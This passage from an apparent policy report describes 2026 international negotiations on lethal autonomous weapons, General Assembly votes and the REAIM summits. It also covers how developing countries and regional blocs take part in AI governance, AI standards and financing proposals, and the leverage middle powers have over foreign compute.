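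The experts met for the last time under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted a final report by consensus, according to a UN (2026) transcript of their Dutch chair's presentation. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Still, the review conference in November started with a common text and mainly had to decide whether to turn it into a treaty.

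### The review conference of November 2026

A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the CCW committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Both proposals aimed at a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

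Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and much of the bargaining took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate changed overnight.

| Stage | Task | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly specifying and codifying existing law |
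| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday 21 November, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument whose legal status states will decide later |

The last change removed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions." *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had used almost the same words when he asked the conference to move towards a binding instrument.

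Accounts differ somewhat on who was responsible for the weaker result. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to Russia's opposition, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which funds pro-treaty work, reports that Russia made the final objections. Under the consensus rule, one state's objection was enough to block a stronger result, so the United States could let Russia take most of the blame.

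The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that states would start drafting an international instrument, which goes further than collecting elements for one. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument.

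The change of verb matters less than the outcome the mandate specifies. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. That mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW mandate specifies only an "instrument", so the experts could spend two years on a text that any party can then block from becoming a protocol.

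### The votes in the General Assembly

A majority in the General Assembly can outvote opponents of a treaty, although the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations. Its First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament, has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The full Assembly then votes again, usually in December. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions.

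| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Consultations in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Small changes in these totals mean little because attendance varies. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that in 2024 Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes between the two stages. The list of opponents is more informative. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* includes Belarus, India and Mali among the five states that voted against in 2023. The United States supported the resolution that year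 but voted against it in October 2026, alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The requests have become more ambitious, but not steadily. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. These were the first talks on the subject in which states outside the CCW had an equal place, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) had anticipated. The next resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not mandate more consultations. It also called for help so that developing countries could take part effectively, but provided no money.

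Even the 2026 resolution calls only for an "instrument", and it leaves the negotiations with the CCW. A government could vote for it and still prefer voluntary guidelines, so the 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in November are a closer measure, though some were only open to one. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

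### The sponsors and their regional conferences

Austria has led the work on the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 30 co-sponsors of the 2025 text, including Costa Rica, the Philippines, Brazil, Mexico, Kazakhstan and Sri Lanka. Twelve co-sponsors were from Latin America and the Caribbean, but only two, Cabo Verde and Sierra Leone, were from Africa. None was a permanent member of the Security Council.

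Several sponsors built support through conferences of their own, starting in their regions:

- Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments in Belén in February 2023. Their communiqué called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.
- Trinidad and Tobago hosted the Caribbean Community in September 2023, and its members adopted a declaration with the same aim.
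- The Philippines brought together governments from the Indo-Pacific in Manila in December 2023.
- Sierra Leone hosted West African states in Freetown in April 2024, where they issued a communiqué in favour of a treaty.
- Austria then held a global conference in Vienna, with more than 140 states, and published a chair's summary.

These meetings included governments that had not joined the CCW or could not keep weapons experts in Geneva. They also allowed states to agree on a position without Russian or American consent. The governments at Belén and at Freetown each agreed on a communiqué, so those texts are better evidence of their positions than Austria's summary.

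The Non-Aligned Movement formally supports a binding treaty. In 2018 Venezuela submitted a paper to the expert group on behalf of the Movement's members in the CCW, calling for a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Movement therefore backed the two-part approach several years before the current draft existed. At its summits in Baku in 2019 and Kampala in 2024, it described the need for such an instrument as urgent.

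The Movement's position does not bind its members' votes. Belarus and North Korea, both members, voted against the 2026 resolution. Pakistan has been much closer to the common position. It was the first country to call for a ban, in 2013, and told the 2026 review conference that its decision would decide whether the CCW remained credible.

### India's position

India, a major military power and a founder of the Movement, has opposed a treaty but has become less isolated in the General Assembly. It voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2024), its Permanent Mission to the UN argued that talks outside the CCW would duplicate effort. India voted in favour in November 2025, and in *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2025) the mission thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. The sponsors probably helped win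 India's vote by not mandating another round of consultations in New York, a forum where India had no veto.

India wants the CCW to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, presents India as a champion of flexible, voluntary commitments to human accountability. India has long borders and disputes with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, so it has military reasons not to rule out autonomous weapons. Lex International named India, the United States, Russia and Israel as main opponents of negotiations in September 2026, but India was not among the five states that voted against the resolution the following month.

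India supports human responsibility for the use of force. At UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said this responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. He also wanted developing countries to have equitable access to AI and warned that too many separate initiatives could produce competing rules. The talks followed UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the Assembly's first on military AI in general.

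India and Russia both insist that the CCW is the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. Russia made the same argument in 2023 when it explained its vote against the first resolution, according to the UN General Assembly record. Their motives may differ, but keeping the discussions in the CCW gives each of them a veto. The best argument for the CCW is that it includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

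### The REAIM summits

Autonomous weapons are only one use of AI in war. Armed forces also use it to analyse intelligence, suggest targets and plan operations, while a person formally makes the decisions. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to discuss these wider military uses. The summits are plurilateral and produce voluntary texts.

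| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom | Spain |
| Attendance | Participants from about 100 countries | 96 countries | 85 countries |
| Endorsements | About 60 | About 60 | 35 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |
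| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |

The Hague text called for responsible use of military AI in general terms. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the Dutch hosts had not invited Russia. The Seoul *Blueprint for Action* was more specific and included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. India endorsed neither text. In A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine were among those that endorsed them.

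As a co-host in Seoul, Kenya helped prepare the meeting, whereas African governments had no such part in the talks that produced most earlier military AI guidelines. But support fell by more than 40 per cent between the second and third summits, even though the commitments remained voluntary. This weakens the American argument that voluntary norms are the practical alternative to a treaty, since the United States itself declined the latest set. However, the more specific principles may have put off some governments that were content with a general statement.

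### What the United States and China said

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", without limiting this to military use.

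The two phrases allow different practices. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a computer's list is involved in each decision but may have little control over it. Without a text, other governments cannot know which weapons or decisions Bessent meant. Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower promise earlier, in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that point.

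Diplomats could still use the Shenzhen remarks by asking either government to repeat them in writing. The remarks did not change the outcome in Geneva that month, where the United States continued to oppose a mandate for binding rules. States that want a treaty therefore have an oral assurance about human involvement from one of the two leading AI powers and a more general statement from the other.

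### A treaty without the main producers

Supporters of a treaty often infer from the votes that the majority could write one without the United States or Russia. The landmine ban is a strong precedent. CCW talks on landmines ended in May 1996 with limits that many states thought too weak. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December 1997.

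Norway repeated the method after CCW talks on cluster munitions failed in November 2006. These weapons scatter many small bombs, some of which can kill civilians years later. Norway gathered 49 states in Oslo in February 2007, 46 of them agreed to seek a ban, and 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Both efforts began with fewer supporters than the 98 states willing to consider binding rules on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly could also vote to call a conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

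A majority of states can produce a treaty, but they cannot bind states that do not join it. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster-munition treaty. India says it needs landmines to defend its long borders until effective alternatives are available. Brazil, which produces cluster munitions, has also stayed out of the cluster-munition treaty, although it was one of the seven states that led the effort in Geneva. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

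The landmine treaty led its members to destroy more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and for years even some countries outside it avoided using or exporting mines. But Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and the United States agreed in 2024 to supply them to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia or Belarus, have since left the treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster-munition treaty in 2025.

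Autonomous weapons would be harder to control than landmines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update. Many armies also thought they could do without mines, an old technology, whereas Ukraine and Russia are rapidly adding autonomy to drones because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Türkiye, Iran and Israel also make military drones, so the participation of several middle powers matters.

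A treaty among willing states could still bind its members' armed forces, stop their companies from selling prohibited systems and complicate joint operations with non-members. It could also use a broader definition than Russia or the United States would accept. But producer states would have less reason to stay in the CCW talks if their critics had written the rules elsewhere. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to pursue legal rules outside the CCW. Supporters of a treaty must weigh two more years in the CCW, where any party can block a protocol, against a treaty that would initially cover few of the weapons in use.

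## How developing countries take part, alone and in blocs

Sierra Leone's vote on autonomous weapons counts as much as Russia's in the General Assembly, but most work on AI takes place in meetings without votes. A government's influence in those meetings depends on how many officials it can send, how well they know the subject and whether they help write the text. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, raised this problem in the Security Council in September, saying developing countries should not just receive rules written largely by others.

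### Five meanings of participation

Diplomats use "participation" to mean at least five things: being invited to a meeting, attending it, speaking there, helping write the outcome, and having the means to carry it out. A country may be invited, attend, and speak but still have little effect on the result.

| Form of participation | Main obstacles | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Membership rules, the host's choice | 118 of 193 UN members were in none of seven major initiatives in 2024 |
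| Attendance | Travel costs, visas, short notice | 163 of 193 UN members sent delegations to Geneva in July 2026 |
| Speaking | Little time, overlapping sessions, language | Up to two thematic discussions ran at once in Geneva |
| Drafting | Few technical staff, late drafts | EU members received the "revised" New Delhi text nine days before leaders met |
| Implementation | Money, skills, institutions | 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy in 2024 |

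For most governments, getting invited is now the easiest part of participating in AI governance forums, but more invitations mean more meetings to cover. The Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN fund for digital projects, describes international digital cooperation as so complex and scattered that developing countries with small budgets struggle to be heard.

Attendance depends on money that the UN does not reliably have. Resolution 79/325 encourages, but does not oblige, donors to pay for participants from developing countries to travel to the Dialogue. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue, four organisations contributed money or help in kind for the Geneva meeting: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. The UN does not say how many people they supported.

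Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation offered a fellowship for activists, researchers, local officials and others from countries that receive development aid. Applicants had to apply to both the UN and the foundation, according to the foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship*. CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* reports that the fellowship covered international travel, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva. This was useful to civil society, but it could not replace a foreign ministry's travel budget.

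Visas are another obstacle, though nobody seems to have counted how many people they kept away. In its April 2026 *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co-Chairs*, the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales asked for visa assistance and supporting documents, travel funding, and help with broadband costs for people joining online. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the process "partly open", with medium barriers for civil society.

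If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours of the two-day programme. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 8 April, Uruguay asked for a longer session for governments. It also asked how all delegations would get a chance to speak and whether there would be interpretation. Without interpretation, a delegate who can follow a discussion in English may still find it hard to argue about technical wording.

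A government can change a forum's outcome most directly by helping to draft it, but high attendance from developing countries does not guarantee them a role in drafting. In July 2025, ITU held an earlier AI governance meeting in Geneva with over 9,000 participants, 76 per cent from developing countries, according to the host's figures in Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*. The outcome was a ten-point summary by the two co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France (Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*).

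The UN defends ending the Dialogue with a co-chairs' summary, saying this lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. The argument has some merit, because negotiations often continue late into the night in small rooms, and a mission with two diplomats cannot follow them all. But a small state that dislikes a sentence in a summary can only complain to the chairs, whereas in a negotiation it could propose an amendment or withhold its consent.

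Carrying out an agreement takes the most resources. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, found that 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy in 2024, and many of the others had no clear plan to put theirs into practice. The report sorts countries into five levels of AI capacity, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and describes countries as able to participate effectively in international talks from the second level up. Poor capacity at home also weakens a country in these talks, because a government without AI specialists has nobody to brief its ambassador on a draft.

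### How the G77 forms a position

Joining a bloc allows a small mission to share this work. A different country chairs the G77 each year, and Uruguay is the chair in 2026. Members' diplomats in New York work on a common draft until nobody objects, and the chair then delivers it for the whole group. Foreign ministers set the group's broader positions at an annual meeting. The fiftieth took place on 25 September 2026, according to the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026). Members can still make their own speeches, so a state with one diplomat for all digital matters can rely on the common statement for most points and keep that diplomat's time for one or two.

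Before the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, the G77 pressed for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" that would keep states' priorities at the centre. It made this request in January, and also asked for financing and technology transfer from developed countries. In April it went through the draft programme almost line by line.

| What the G77 raised in April | What happened by the end of the Dialogue |
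|---|---|
| Travel support for developing countries | Four contributors; number of travellers not published |
| No overlapping meetings | Up to two thematic discussions at once |
| Member states as co-chairs of the themes | One state and one non-governmental co-chair for each |
| Discussion of a Global Fund on AI | Guterres pressed for it; absent from the co-chairs' points of convergence |
| AI's use of energy, water and minerals | Guterres pressed for a transparency initiative; also absent from those points |
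| Openings for partnerships and pledges | An online hub with more than 350 initiatives and commitments |

The G77 did best on how the meeting was organised and worst on funding. The co-chairs' summary calls for "sustained investment" but names no fund, donor or amount. The 350 entries in the hub are hard to assess as a group because they come from many kinds of organisation and mix new commitments with existing initiatives and announcements.

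In Geneva, the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted capacity-building to go beyond isolated training courses and become a permanent part of international cooperation. It also asked for a working system of voluntary financing, a Dialogue that helps governments find partners, and better coordination within the UN. The G77 recognised the importance of safe and trustworthy AI in one short passage near the end of its statement, and added that countries need practical support to apply such principles.

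The G77's joint statements leave out much of what individual members want, because they have to suit 134 governments. The group includes Singapore, which leads international tests of AI agents, and Chad, where most people are not online. The G77's Geneva statement does not mention frontier models, incident reports or capability thresholds. But Costa Rica, a G77 member, proposed shared safety tests and compatible incident reports at the same meeting, and Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed the Call two months later. The joint statement alone therefore understates developing countries' interest in safety.

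The process can also add demands that matter greatly to only some members. In April the G77 wanted the Dialogue to consider how "unilateral coercive measures" affect access to AI. This is the UN's term for sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval. Cuba and Iran have an obvious interest in the subject, while a government that wants American investment may accept the phrase to preserve unity.

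Members' own statements give a fuller picture of their positions than the bloc's statements do. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that during the General Debate in September, Pakistan supported calls to slow down frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This position combines a safety demand with a condition on access, and would be hard to derive from what the bloc said.

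### The Non-Aligned Movement's narrower role

Most members of the Non-Aligned Movement are also in the G77. At the UN, the Movement has traditionally concentrated on peace and security and the G77 on economic questions. This division helps explain why the Movement's clearest position on AI is its call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, while most of its members discuss civilian AI through the G77.

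The Non-Aligned Movement's texts pass through several levels. At the January 2024 summit in Kampala, two committees worked on the outcome document, foreign ministers from the 103 states present were to adopt it, and heads of state would then approve it, according to the Daily Monitor's *NAM ministers to adopt outcomes today, 103 states present*. Ministers met again in Kampala in October 2025 to review progress, according to the movement's *Kampala Declaration* (2025). Governments can cite such a text for years, which is useful in slow arms-control talks. But the procedure is poorly suited to a subject like frontier AI, where the facts may change several times between summits.

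Dória and de Carvalho find that large Global South states cooperate more closely on specific issues, such as critical minerals or climate finance, than on the basis of a shared identity. This fits the record on AI. The G77 can agree in detail on travel support and financing because nearly all its members would benefit, but it has said little about who should inspect frontier models, a question on which China's interests differ from Kenya's.

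### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration

Regional organisations are smaller and can be more specific. The African Union's Executive Council, made up of foreign or other ministers, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. It covers the period to 2030 and recommends that governments write national strategies, invest in data, skills and computing power, reduce risks such as bias and job losses, and cooperate across borders. The strategy is not binding, and most of its recommendations depend on national budgets.

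In April 2025, Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, where nearly 50 African governments backed the Africa Declaration on AI. The declaration proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, combining public, private and philanthropic money, and an Africa AI Council to guide the work. Smart Africa, an alliance of governments based in Kigali, has since set up the council, but the fund is much further from operating.

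The African Union's continental AI strategy has probably influenced national policy more than global texts so far. Kenya published its own AI strategy in March 2025, and several other African governments have also published theirs, although some had started before the continental strategy appeared. Among global texts, the strategy's influence is clearest in the G20's AI for Africa Initiative, which covers several of the same priorities. The African Union could argue for those priorities as a full G20 member.

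### ASEAN's guide and safety network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) began with advice to companies. Its digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in Singapore in February 2024. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and explains how companies can apply them. For example, a company can decide how much human involvement a system needs based on how likely and how serious the possible harm is. Much of the guide follows a framework that Singapore had already published for its own companies.

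ASEAN's AI guide is voluntary, which made agreement possible among countries with very different political systems and income levels. ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. Members can go further, and Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025. A company that operates across the region therefore has a common vocabulary to work with, but its legal duties vary by country.

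In October 2025, ASEAN leaders meeting in Kuala Lumpur agreed to create an AI safety network, which Malaysia had championed. The network is meant to connect officials and researchers so that countries without a testing institute can learn from those that have one. It can advise governments but cannot order a developer to change a model. The network can build on Singapore's experience of leading joint tests in several languages.

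ASEAN's wording is hard to trace in global texts because its principles resemble those the OECD adopted five years earlier. Its influence is easier to see in technical work, such as the comparison with the G7's framework that Japan described in Geneva. Such comparisons could help ASEAN companies show foreign customers that they already meet similar requirements.

### Latin America's ministerial declarations

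Latin American and Caribbean governments have no regional organisation that leads on AI, so ministers have worked through a series of meetings. About 20 countries backed the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, at a forum that Chile organised with UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank. They committed to ethical AI that reflects the region's cultures and languages, and agreed to work towards an intergovernmental council. In August 2024, seventeen countries signed a declaration in Cartagena, Colombia, on governance, skills and regional cooperation. Two months later, ministers adopted a regional roadmap in Montevideo.

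None of these declarations is binding, and none created a regional fund. Their wording draws heavily on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, so in this case ideas moved mainly from the global level to the regional one. The most tangible regional product is probably Latam-GPT, an open language model built with data from the region. Researchers led by Chile's national AI centre developed it with partners in many countries, largely outside the ministers' process.

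Participants in a side event at the Geneva Dialogue thought the region was still far from using AI effectively, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026). Delegates from the Cayman Islands, a British territory, said AI companies were arriving before local people were trained to work for them, so outsiders were taking the jobs. The Caymans are much richer than most of the region, so money alone does not solve the problem.

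Latin America has had more influence through its diplomats than through its declarations. El Salvador co-chaired the first UN Dialogue, Uruguay speaks for the G77 in 2026, and Costa Rica helped design both the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

### Technical standards

Many of the detailed rules for AI come from bodies that few foreign ministers attend. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI. One national standards body represents each country and has one vote if it joins the committee as a participating member, so Rwanda could formally have the same vote as Germany.

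Standards work at ISO favours countries with many experts. Engineers propose a standard, write drafts and answer comments over about three years, and the person who writes the first draft often decides what the others discuss. These experts are normally paid by their employers rather than by ISO, and large technology companies can afford to send staff to many meetings. A standards office in a poor country may have one official covering AI, telecommunications and electrical safety.

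ISO's correspondent members, mostly from smaller economies, can observe its work but cannot vote on standards. ITU, which also writes technical standards for AI, is open to all UN members. Companies can join ITU too, for a fee, and they supply much of the technical work, so having a seat does not make up for a country's shortage of specialists.

These standards are voluntary, but they can determine whether a company can export. World Trade Organization rules direct members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, so a government that later disagrees with a standard on AI testing may have to justify departing from it. In the EU, companies that follow the European standards supporting the AI Act are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and only European bodies vote on those standards.

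The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, published its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* in 2026. The statement calls for these countries to take a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. It also calls for interoperability without uniformity, so that countries can adapt their rules to local conditions. Paying their experts' salaries and travel for three years would do more to help them take part than another invitation, because a delegate who attends one meeting can seldom change a draft that others have discussed for months.

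According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 brief by the UN's Scientific Panel found weaker safeguards in some languages. The joint tests that Singapore led also found this. A standard that requires testing only in English would miss such failures.

### Following the money

The Secretary-General's July 2025 report on financing proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of countries at the lowest level acquire basic skills, data, computing power and models. The report gives these countries priority because private investors have little reason to lend to them.

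Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money, but the report suggests several other sources:

- Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. On $300 billion of transactions, this would bring in $30 million to $150 million.
- Donors could make legally binding pledges over many years, and the fund could sell bonds against them to raise money at once, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does.
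- Creditor countries could cancel debt if the debtor spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity.

The donation from platforms is partly inspired by a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments imposed the airline charge by law, whereas technology companies could decline to donate. Bonds would provide money quickly, but donors might still be paying for chips years after the chips had become obsolete.

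In February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at the New Delhi summit, as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported. He said this was less than one per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to a UN text of the speech. In April the G77 noticed that the fund was missing from the draft programme for the Dialogue, and in July Guterres was still asking for it. By early December there was no public sign that the fund had opened or that any government had paid into it.

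| Initiative | Amount proposed or sought | Publicly known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | $3 billion | No contributions announced |
| Digital Cooperation Fund | Separate targets for each project | $8.6 million in commitments by March 2026, for all digital work |
| Africa AI Fund (Kigali) | $60 billion | No payments reported |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years | Preparing to start in five countries |

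Since 2023, nine governments and three private foundations have committed a total of $8.6 million to the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The governments include Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The money covers open-source software, safeguards for public digital systems and work with city mayors as well as AI, while Guterres's target for AI alone is about 350 times as large.

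African initiatives have announced far larger sums. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. They hope to coordinate $1 billion a year from governments, banks and private investors, but have not promised this sum as aid. In October, UNDP (2026) described plans to study each country's needs, prepare projects and then bring in investors. The initiative is to grow from five countries to 20 by the end of 2027.

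In November, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another $10 billion fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Such proposals may help attract investors, but they can also compete for the same ones. The Secretary-General had already warned in 2025 that several announcements on financing AI capacity did not make clear where the money would come from. He calculated that even if the Kigali fund covered all of Africa, recent initiatives might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

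Training has moved faster because it is cheap. In September 2026 the African Development Bank, UNDP's AI hub, Google and the learning platform Apolitical launched a free programme for African officials, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). China has separately offered 5,000 training places. The Scientific Panel warns in its brief that, besides trained people, countries need institutions, relevant data and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Officials who complete a course may have little opportunity to use it if their office has no budget or mandate for AI.

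In Geneva, the South Centre demanded a move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". It supports the Global Fund and argues that access to AI without the ability to use it is not inclusion. It also wants technology transfer to be mandatory, which the Dialogue has no power to order. The demand for measurement is easier to meet. The UN could begin by publishing how many people received travel support, and donors could report payments separately from pledges.

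### How Costa Rica gained influence

Costa Rica has about five million people, no army and no frontier AI company, but it helped write the rules for the UN's two AI bodies, and one of its ministers co-chaired the Dialogue's session on safety. It gained this influence by taking on demanding procedural jobs in a few subjects over many years.

Costa Rica first built a reputation in arms control. Its ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez presided over the 2017 negotiations on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in February 2023 the country hosted the Belén conference on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica also belongs to both the OECD and the G77, so its diplomats could talk to rich and developing countries as fellow members.

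These connections made Costa Rica a natural partner for Spain when the General Assembly needed two countries to lead the talks on resolution 79/325. Co-facilitators hear every government's objections and decide which compromise to put in the next draft. They cannot impose a text, but other delegations spend most of their time responding to the co-facilitators' draft. Costa Rica's foreign minister and Spain's prime minister both spoke when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025.

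In Geneva, the co-chairs' summary included little of what Costa Rica had proposed for 2027. A country that leads a session can present an idea to other governments, but it needs allies to keep that idea in the final text.

Other small states can follow a similar route, because the president of the General Assembly appoints the Dialogue's co-chairs and can choose any member. On 16 October 2026 the president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to lead the New York meeting. The job takes months. At the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Egriselda López of El Salvador called it "quite a journey" and said that organising something for the first time was not easy. Williams and Cha will also have to find common understandings among governments, so Saint Kitts and Nevis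 will help choose the wording from which larger states start.

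## What middle powers can bargain with

Saint Kitts and Nevis can help choose the wording of a UN text, but OpenAI and the US government can still ignore it. To change what they do, a state needs leverage, which means control over something the other side would be hurt by losing. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute who interviewed former American and Dutch officials, gives three conditions for using leverage: the leading power must have no easy substitute, it must lose more from an interruption than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation, at least for a time. Several middle powers control things that the AI industry needs, but hardly any meet all three conditions alone.

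### Dependence on foreign compute

According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, in October 2025. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 between them, about a fourteenth of the American total.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Foreign cloud providers own most of the infrastructure in Britain and run it through a "control plane", the software that manages the servers. Researchers at the University of Oxford warn that if these companies or their governments restricted access, machines in Britain could become unusable.

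In 2026 allied governments learned that the US government could quickly end their access to an American company's models, even when the company had approved it. Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries could use Mythos 5, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that the government later lifted both restrictions.

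Such orders also have a downside for the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by University of Surrey researchers, compares them with satellite navigation. The mere possibility that Washington would deny others the GPS signal led Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, and China to build BeiDou. Unexplained restrictions on AI could push allies into the same expensive duplication. This threat would be slow to carry out, however. Galileo took more than a decade to offer its first services, and a country without frontier AI may not be able to wait that long.

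### Chip-making machines and components

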